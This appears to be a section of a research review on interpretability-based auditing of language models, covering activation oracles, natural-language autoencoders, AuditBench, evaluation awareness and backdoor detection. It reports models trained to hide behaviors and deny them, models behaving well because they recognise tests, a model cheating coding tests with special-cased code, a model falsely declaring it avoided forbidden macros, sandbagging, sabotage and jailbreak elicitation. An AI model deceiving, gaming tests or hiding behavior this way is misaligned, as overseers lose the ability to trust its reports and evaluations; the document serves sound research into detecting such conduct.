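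A narrower test is whether a tool can recover a single secret. Karvonen and colleagues tried their activation oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the secret-word guessing game, with 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed an extra instruction, given in code, that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle needed only one question, while researchers had tuned the earlier methods by hand for each secret.

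Methods that don't look inside the model sometimes did as well as oracles. The best of these methods had the model write the user's next message, starting from words such as "The secret is". Oracles matched or beat it on two of the three kinds of secret that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

In another test, an agent had to use an oracle's answers to work out how a model's training had changed it. The models had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the score for naming the subject without noticing that the advice was bad. An earlier method that compares activations before and after training did equally well, and agents that could only talk to the models did slightly worse. Higher scores may not have been possible, because most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

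Huang and colleagues tested whether their predictive concept decoder could recognize a jailbreak. They used three jailbreak templates to get Llama 3.1 8B to explain how to do 50 harmful things, such as building a bomb. They then asked the decoder, a LatentQA reader and Llama itself what the model was thinking about. In one template, a student dreams about a class on the forbidden subject. The decoder mentioned the harmful request in 50% of these cases, and the other two each did so in less than 30%. Results for the other templates varied widely, though the decoder did best on average.

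In another test, a user asked Llama for a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a hint, calling it a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever calculation. The LatentQA reader and a version of the decoder that received the full activations were much more likely than Llama to mention the hint. The ordinary decoder, limited to 16 concepts, mentioned it at a meaningful rate only after the longest training run tested.

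Both tests have a weakness that Li and colleagues pointed out in other tests of activation readers. The harmful request and the hint were in the prompt, so an activation reader could have passed by recovering that text. The tests still show that an activation reader can reveal something the model's output doesn't disclose, but a person with the transcript could have seen it too.

Huang and colleagues ran a further experiment in which the text contained no clue to the answer. They gave Llama the message "Hi." and added a direction for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to its activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than the LatentQA reader or Llama did. However, a concept that researchers insert may be easier to read than one that arises while the model works. When the researchers compared lists of labeled concepts instead of answers, an SAE's list included more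 relevant concepts than the decoder's.

### AuditBench

A test with only one hidden fault might favor one tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different hidden behaviors. These included constant flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations, and the other half from documents that described it.

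Many of the models would have been easy to catch without further training. Those that had learned their behavior from documents initially admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, and the others on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to admit it, using either a weaker or a stronger method, and report that the stronger one reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made 10 guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 16 runs on each of the 56 models.

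| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The target continues many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| The target writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| The target continues many replies whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated test for dangerous behavior | 30.9% |
| A version of the target with its activations shifted toward honesty | 22.3% |

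The three best tools each use a second AI model to write varied prompts, run the target model on all of them, and give the investigator the results, without examining the target's internals. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. The text-completion tool worked especially well on models trained on documents, probably because plain text resembles their training data.

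The five tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned their hidden behavior from documents and had been trained less strongly not to admit it. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to admit the behavior, the tools lowered it by three or four percentage points. SAEs helped little overall.

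Activation oracles were among the best of the five. On the easiest version of the model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, an SAE in 8 and an oracle in 14, but two of the prompting tools each succeeded in 15. On the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have made the connection.

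The comparison also doesn't settle which tools find the most problems for the resources they use. Sheshadri and colleagues limited the investigator to 25,000 tokens of its own output, but didn't count the tools' output or the compute needed to train an SAE or an oracle. Their 13 conditions didn't include NLAs, which Anthropic introduced later in 2026. The results still count against the view that auditors need to read activations, since asking more varied questions found more of the faults.

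### Suspicions that Claude doesn't voice

Before a company releases a real model, no one has a list of its faults. One concern is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the model may then behave better than it would in normal use. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it could also recognize one without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, using their NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens per transcript. They counted a transcript if even one description referred to a test. The share of transcripts counted was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In ordinary conversations on claude.ai, the share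 was under 1%.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should raise or lower them. They found a direction in Claude's activations by comparing a prompt about being tested with a similar prompt about something else. Adding this direction produced more signs of test awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it produced fewer. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate of test awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the drops were small enough to be chance.

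These experiments are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to suspicion, but the percentages are harder to interpret. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, reading 50 descriptions per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate on claude.ai suggests such errors are rare in ordinary conversations, but they could be more common in text that looks like a test.

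Some SWE-bench transcripts counted as signs of test awareness because a description identified the benchmark's format, but a model could recognize a familiar kind of problem without believing that anyone was watching it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

### The misreported tool result

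Automated tests before the release of Opus 4.6 showed that it sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one case, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number.

Claude's instructions were to report tool results accurately, so answering 491 instead of giving the tool's result could have been deception. But the NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 while reading the problem and used that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

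They then used an attribution graph to check the explanation the NLA had suggested. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem. When Claude wrote its answer, both 491 and the tool's 492 influenced it, but 491 did so more strongly.

The training data supported another NLA finding. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt and long before Claude replied in Russian. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

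### Faults that nobody planted

People might have thought of these explanations without an NLA. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four published successes of NLAs, including the misreported tool result and the language switching. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone, so these examples don't show that NLAs are a better source of ideas than a capable model. A correct guess still needs evidence, which the graph and the training data provided.

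Their main experiment, which Bazzani and Mossing cited, tested oracles, NLAs and SAEs on unexpected behavior that no one had planted. An AI system ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picked out strange responses. It then edited the prompts to see what made the behavior more or less common. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread the code randomNum(10, 2), which returns a whole number from 2 to 11. It answered 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

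The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. Opus could also use one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone.

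The result was the same for two target models, whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to find better prompts and settings for the tools, without success.

The tools improved some of Opus's predictions, but these gains were offset by cases where the tools misled it or left out what mattered. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, which Opus could already see, but rarely connected the two. The NLA output explicitly stated a cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

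Planted faults may be easier for activation readers to find because they often produce activations that don't fit the text. If the word "moon" is strongly active in a conversation that never mentions it, an auditor can guess that it is the secret. With "max" and "min", the cause was visible in the prompt, but it was hard to know that it mattered.

Anthropic uses these tools in its published safety reports on new models, for instance to support claims about what a model believed when it broke a rule. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think the tools can still be valuable there, because the behaviors in these reports are more complex than most of the ones they tested and there is often no other way to check. But they advise treating any claim about causes as only suggestive, and separating evidence already in the transcript from evidence that only the tools provide.

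### What the audits haven't tested

Models that researchers have altered may differ from models whose faults emerge during normal training. Training on one narrow behavior can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make the tools look better than they are. The main AuditBench results also come from one base model, and the reward-model audit covers one model with one objective.

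Some planted faults are easy to see. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. But the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing, so this result doesn't show that the procedure would catch a model that was trying to avoid detection.

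None of these comparisons gave agents a tool for tracing circuits, which is the biggest gap for this dispute. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues excluded experiments that change activations because their agents could have used such experiments to reproduce the answer instead of predicting it. They suggest that explaining a behavior's cause may require access to the model's weights or circuits, although the activations might also contain the information and current tools might fail to extract it. Researchers could test this by giving some agents a circuit-tracing tool and others an activation reader, with the same compute budget and the same faults to investigate.

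## Does safety require breadth, and are shallow descriptions enough?

Since the audits haven't compared circuit tracing with activation readers, the choice between them still depends largely on argument. The argument for automation goes back to the letter in which Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in 2024. They compared a person trying to understand an AI system to an explorer in a vast cavern, and wanted teams of AI agents to map every part of it for the explorer. People struggle with this, they wrote, because a model's activations run to megabytes of numbers, its training data is on the scale of the internet, and its possible behaviors multiply with the number of possible prompts. Steinhardt has developed the argument in several essays since. It needs four claims to be true:

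1. A dangerous mechanism could be anywhere in a model.
2. People can't search everywhere by hand.
3. AI systems can search everywhere and report what they find in language that people can check.
4. Those reports will be accurate enough to act on.

### Ruling out danger and explaining an incident

Breadth matters most when the goal is to rule out a danger, because the danger could be anywhere in the model. For example, a company about to release a model would like to know that no input will lead it to sabotage a customer's systems, but a single unexamined mechanism could make that assurance false. An investigator who already has a transcript of the sabotage needs to understand much less of the model, because she can start from the output and work back to whatever influenced it.

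Much of today's safety work resembles an investigator's. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision, and answering these questions doesn't require a map of the whole model.

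Still, as a commenter on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out, a perfect answer to even one question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. An investigator who finds one cause of the sabotage may have missed another. She can remove the first cause and check whether the sabotage stops, which is often good enough for an investigation but not for a guarantee.

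Ordinary testing can't provide the guarantee either. If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* test conversations is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

The chance of seeing no catastrophe in *n* tests falls to 5% when *p*, the chance of a catastrophe in each test, is about 3/*n*. A million tests without a catastrophe therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in a million. There could still be about 3,000 catastrophes in a billion conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognize a test.

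The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate such rates without waiting for a failure to appear. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the process ARC hopes to build. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behavior. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, they would estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, then train the model to lower it. ARC is still working on the components of this process. If it worked, it would provide breadth without describing anything in words, so a need for breadth doesn't by itself favor language-based methods.

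Describing every component in words also doesn't rule out a danger, since the danger could come from a combination of components whose individual descriptions are all harmless. Another commenter on Gao's essay, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of a model's possible inputs and still have no explanation that holds for all of them. Such a collection of explanations could be very broad, but it would be least reliable on inputs outside the regions studied, which are the inputs that worry safety researchers most.

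### How far human labor goes

Human labor limits circuit work much more severely than it limits labeling. The expert whose descriptions Choi and colleagues compared with automated ones spent six hours on 100 neurons. At that pace, describing all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 27,500 hours, or 14 years of full-time work for one person. A large company could afford that, but it would be a foolish way to spend the money, since the automated descriptions cost $21,000 in total and scored slightly better.

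Gao and colleagues at OpenAI needed about a day to explain the circuit for each of three simple tasks, in tiny models trained to have small circuits. Nobody knows how many such tasks a commercial model can do, or how long it would take to explain a typical one.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He hopes to start with a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, rather than have researchers go through today's largest models by hand. He expects that studying it would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. If the same patterns recur inside many models, researchers could also build knowledge of those patterns into faster methods.

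As evidence of progress, Gao compares the circuit for the indirect-object task with circuits from his team's sparse models. The older circuit has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels (the separate numbers it works with), for a total of 1,664 channels, not counting neurons. His team can explain behaviors he considers roughly as complex with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text instead of just the task's sentences.

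The comparison favors the new circuits because their models were trained under a constraint that forced circuits to be small. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models. He also concedes that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team chose. So even for models trained this way, a few clear circuits haven't led to an explanation of the whole model.

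One commenter on the essay, who supports ambitious interpretability, thinks the approach could succeed with perhaps ten years and a great deal of AI labor. AI systems can already run some causal experiments on circuits, although often badly. If they improve, they could do detailed studies on a scale that people can't. The shortage of human labor is therefore a good reason to automate, but not to settle for short descriptions.

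### Can people check the reports?

A report that nobody can check would just give people a second AI system to trust. Steinhardt's main answer is that discovering a problem is often much harder than verifying it. In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026), he plans an assistant that backs its answers with experiments that people can run themselves. One of his examples concerns *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can:

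1. A user asks in which situations the model sandbags.
2. The assistant writes a short program. It has a language model write 20 tasks that fit some description, such as "moderately difficult coding tasks".
3. The program gives the model each task twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label.
4. Another language model rates the skill shown in each answer from 0 to 10. The program counts a result as sandbagging if the unlabeled answers average more than 1.5 points higher.
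5. The assistant proposes task descriptions that should produce such a gap, and the user reruns the program to see whether they do.

To propose good descriptions, the assistant has to reason backward from a result to its likely causes. Steinhardt gets this from ordinary next-token prediction with a simple trick. In the training examples, the program prints whether the gap exceeded 1.5 *before* it prints the task description. An assistant trained to predict the rest of the printout therefore has to estimate

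P(task description | gap > 1.5)

The Transluce plan calls for about 100,000 programs, based on experiments in some 10,000 research papers, and about 10,000 inputs for each program, which would give about a billion training examples. Each recorded result is correct in the sense that the program did produce it, even if the program misrepresents the paper that inspired it.

But a result can be correct without answering the intended question. The safety label might make the model write more cautious answers, which the rating model then marks down, even though the model isn't holding anything back on purpose. A model that sandbags only when a test looks realistic might ignore such an obvious label. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that a program of this kind can express any *well-defined* question about a model, but people still have to decide whether the program captures what they meant. The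 plan includes human evaluators for this, and its target is for them to rate the assistant's programs and explanations as accurate on a majority of questions. That target is sensible for an early system, but much too low for deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to release.

Rare behaviors need more than prediction, so the plan adds reinforcement learning. Suppose someone wants to know when a model spontaneously switches languages. The assistant proposes a range of prompts *x* and responses *y*, with *q*(*x*, *y*) as the probability it gives each pair, and receives

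reward = average of [ln *p*₀(*x*) + ln *p*(*y* | *x*) − ln *q*(*x*, *y*) + λ × *J*(*x*, *y*)]

The first term favors natural prompts, and the second favors responses that the model under study would give. The third rewards variety. In the last term, *J* is a language model's judgment of whether the response shows the behavior, and λ sets the weight of that judgment. Asking the model to answer half in Spanish would score badly, because the switch would no longer be spontaneous. A prompt that quotes a Spanish proverb and asks what it means could score much higher. The reward discourages discoveries that are technically correct but would never come up in normal use.

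Steinhardt presented initial results from this work in *Oversight Foundation Models*, a talk in September 2026. The results came from assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters and included scaling laws for finding prompts that elicit a given behavior. Scaling laws describe how performance changes with the size of the model and its training. The task suits the approach well because anyone can check a success by running the prompt.

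Failures to find a danger are much harder to check, although the possibility of an undiscovered danger was the main reason to search everywhere. Another of Steinhardt's programs looks for a hidden objective, defined as a goal that the model's replies advance in over 60% of situations and that the model denies having when asked directly. If the assistant proposes "avoid being replaced" and the program confirms it, the user has solid evidence. If the assistant finds no such goal, the user has nothing to rerun and must rely on the assistant's record on other models with known objectives.

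### The same heads, labeled and explained

Even a thorough and truthful set of descriptions may leave out what matters. The table illustrates this with the heads in the indirect-object circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to give "Mary" as the recipient of John's drink. It compares what Wang and colleagues found each kind of head does with invented examples of the labels a system might produce from the heads' attention alone.

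| Heads | Possible label | What the circuit study found |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Attend to an earlier name | Copy that name to the output |
| Negative name movers | Attend to an earlier name | Lower that name's score |
| Backup name movers | Attend to names, with little effect on the answer | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | Attend to the repeated name | Stop the name movers from copying it |

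Even if all the labels are accurate, they don't distinguish the heads that promote "Mary" from the heads that oppose it, and they make the backup heads look unimportant. They also don't show that the S-inhibition heads work by suppressing the name they attend to.

Suppose heads like these produced a harmful answer instead of a name. A safety team might ablate the three name movers and see almost no change, since in GPT-2 small the backup heads keep the lead of "Mary" within 5% of normal. The team could easily conclude that the name movers had nothing to do with the harm. Or it might remove a head that attends to the dangerous content, without realizing that the head was suppressing the harmful answer.

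Better automated descriptions would fix some of this. Measuring each head's effect on the output, for example, would show that the negative name movers lower a name's score. The backup heads are harder to describe because their role shows up only after an experiment disables other heads. An automated method can describe every component in a model and still have tested almost none of the ways they depend on one another, because there are so many combinations. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 487,344 groups of three, and Llama 3.1 8B's neurons form more than 100 billion pairs.

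Gao uses debugging to illustrate the kind of understanding that labels don't provide. Programmers often look for a bug by adding lines that print a value at some point in the program. Each printout gives a little information, and together they can mislead. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and look at everything, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. On his analogy, labeling every neuron is like collecting a very large number of printouts. Gao thinks the fuller understanding matters most when a model's outward behavior can't distinguish between two hypotheses, for example whether the model is scheming.

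He also argues that deeper understanding is more likely to stay useful. Future systems may differ greatly from today's, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. A commenter adds that if developers train a model to avoid whatever a monitoring tool flags, the training may make the problem undetectable to the tool instead of removing it. Someone who understands the cause could correct it directly. This is an advantage if researchers can reach that level of understanding, but so far they have explained only small circuits.

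The backup and negative heads are also a difficulty for Gao's side. The commenter who raised the problem of hidden structure had once hoped that detailed analysis could give far more robust answers, even without anything like a proof, but self-repair and negative heads made that person less optimistic. Nobody has explained why the 26-head circuit still fails under some combinations of ablations. Gao concedes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can think of. Two demanding tests would be to replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanations, or to apply causal scrubbing, without making the model any worse. He wants researchers to keep making progress on weaker tests and work up to these. The indirect-object heads show what shallow descriptions leave out, but they don't show that detailed analysis can supply it for a large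 model.

### Information that resists words

Some of what a model represents may be impossible to express in language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much their NLA descriptions improved with training, and on one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. They suggest that the chosen activation might not have contained the information, that the test might have been noisy, or that the information might be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbalizer.

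This could matter for safety if a model has a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a phrase, a description can include it word for word. But the trigger could be an unusual mix of letter frequencies, or a spacing pattern that has no name. The description might then be that the text seems odd, which wouldn't help anyone recognize the trigger elsewhere.

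Another, simpler problem is that the activations may contain no trace of a backdoor if its trigger isn't in the text. In that case, even a perfect activation reader could process a million ordinary conversations without detecting the backdoor. To find it, someone would have to search over possible inputs or examine the weights.

Steinhardt's proposed assistant might do better here than one that only writes descriptions. If it could find 20 inputs that set off the backdoor, people could confirm the behavior and then trace what those inputs do inside the model, even if nobody could say what the inputs had in common. But the assistant would still have to find the inputs, and it would have very little to learn from if the trigger almost never occurs.

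Even a complete description of an activation would leave out how the model computed it. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their NLAs have this limit.

### Learning to predict experiments

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt (2025) accepts much of the argument for depth. He agrees that models build complicated computations out of simpler ones, and thinks researchers who focus on practical safety tasks give this too little weight. But he thinks trying to understand a network completely from the bottom up is very indirect and possibly hopeless. He would rather train an AI assistant on tasks it can't do well without learning how the model works inside.

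Such tasks include predicting the result of an intervention and finding neurons whose ablation turns a behavior on or off. The backup heads show why these tasks are better training targets than describing activations. An assistant with information only about what each head attends to would wrongly predict that removing the name movers ruins the answer, and training would push it toward an account of the circuit that includes the backups. Steinhardt expects that with enough data, an assistant trained this way would come to understand the whole model, even though each answer is about one practical question.

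People then have to find out what the assistant has learned. The predictive concept decoder lets them do this by forcing information through a short list of concepts that a person can inspect. Steinhardt thinks sparse features are valuable mainly for this reason, not because they solve superposition. He suggests replacing the list with something more structured, such as logical formulas.

Suppose the list for a refusal contains "question about drug doses" and "user is a nurse". A reader can't tell whether being a nurse made the refusal more likely or less likely. A formula could make the relationship explicit:

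refuse = (question about drug doses) AND NOT (user is a nurse)

A similar formula could state that a backup head acts when the name movers do not. Formulas wouldn't help with a trigger that has no name, though, because people need to understand every term. They could also become too long to read if the model's rule had thousands of exceptions.

The evidence so far is limited. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked Claude to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior, neither SAEs nor activation readers improved its predictions. But those tools weren't trained to predict the effects of edits, so we can't tell from this result how well Steinhardt's approach would work. The result does suggest that tools trained to reconstruct activations or answer questions about text won't automatically learn how edits change behavior.

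Good predictions wouldn't be enough either, because an assistant could predict thousands of ablations correctly and be just as hard to understand as the model it studies. Passing the assistant's knowledge through a narrow channel makes it readable but also limits what it can convey, as the concept decoder's trouble with jailbreaks showed. Steinhardt suggests rewarding the assistant for how well people can answer questions about the model after reading its explanations, with a language model standing in for the people during most of the training. This is the right goal, but the stand-in might understand explanations that would confuse a person, so researchers would need to keep testing with real people.

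### Useful without being complete

Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind question whether safety needs complete coverage or complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that their team has given up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. They argue that the field's practical successes came from very incomplete understanding, and that a nearly complete account still seems far away. They don't want everyone else to stop trying, and they can't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed with enough time.

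Their main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a circuit for test awareness or a catalog of the model's other concepts.

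The example is a persuasive case for simple tools, but the researchers had a suspicious result and a good guess about its cause. If the fault had left the test scores looking normal, they might not have tried the experiment. Steinhardt wants to search so widely in order to find faults like that.

The DeepMind team also wants researchers to judge their methods by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy task would change your mind about whether you are getting closer to that goal. The team regrets spending much of 2024 on SAEs while measuring mainly how well the SAEs reconstructed activations, since nobody could say what a given reconstruction error meant in practice. They learned more by testing predictions, such as their expectation that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false.

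Some readers thought this approach aimed too low. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have chosen their work by predicting its benefits, and worried that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve the central problem. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to fail at some point and thinks their users are only hoping the methods last long enough. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

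In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

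One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' outputs and written reasoning, which developers have relied on to catch misbehavior, are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the important reasoning happens only in activations, developers need to routinely inspect activations in far more conversations than any team could build circuits for.

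This is breadth across conversations, which is different from describing every component. A monitor that checks a few important concepts in every conversation could be more useful than an unused catalog of a million features. The two companies' decisions also reflect how soon they need results, so the decisions are weak evidence about whether full understanding is eventually possible.

### Searching first, testing second

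The two approaches can work in sequence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs as a convenient source of hypotheses and then checking those hypotheses with other methods that may take more resources, as they did with the misreported tool result.

A case from the testing of Claude Mythos Preview shows how the second step can fall short. The model had instructions not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and added a line to the code declaring that it hadn't. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and saw the line as a way to mislead them, although it had written neither thought down. The researchers then studied awareness of grading in the experiment with odd and even numbers, but that experiment used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a different task, so it doesn't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing. A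 closer test would have changed the suspected belief on the original coding task and checked whether the misleading line disappeared.

When a close study follows, the descriptions don't have to be very accurate in every respect. A false alarm wastes time, but the causal experiment should expose it. A missed danger is much worse, because nobody will run an experiment on something that the search didn't flag. Suppose a model has 20 hidden faults, and a broad search produces 1,000 leads that include 12 of them. At one day per lead, a team of 10 would need 100 working days to check them all. Even if the team made no mistakes, it would still miss eight faults. More precise descriptions would save the team time, but only a search that missed less would find the other eight. (These numbers are invented, and real searches may do much better or worse.)

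To estimate how much a search misses, a team could closely examine a random sample of the neurons that the search classified as harmless. If it examined 300 and found nothing dangerous, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group were dangerous. This check would expose a search that missed many dangerous neurons, but it would do little to rule out a rare danger. One percent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B is still about 4,600, and the danger might lie in how several neurons work together.
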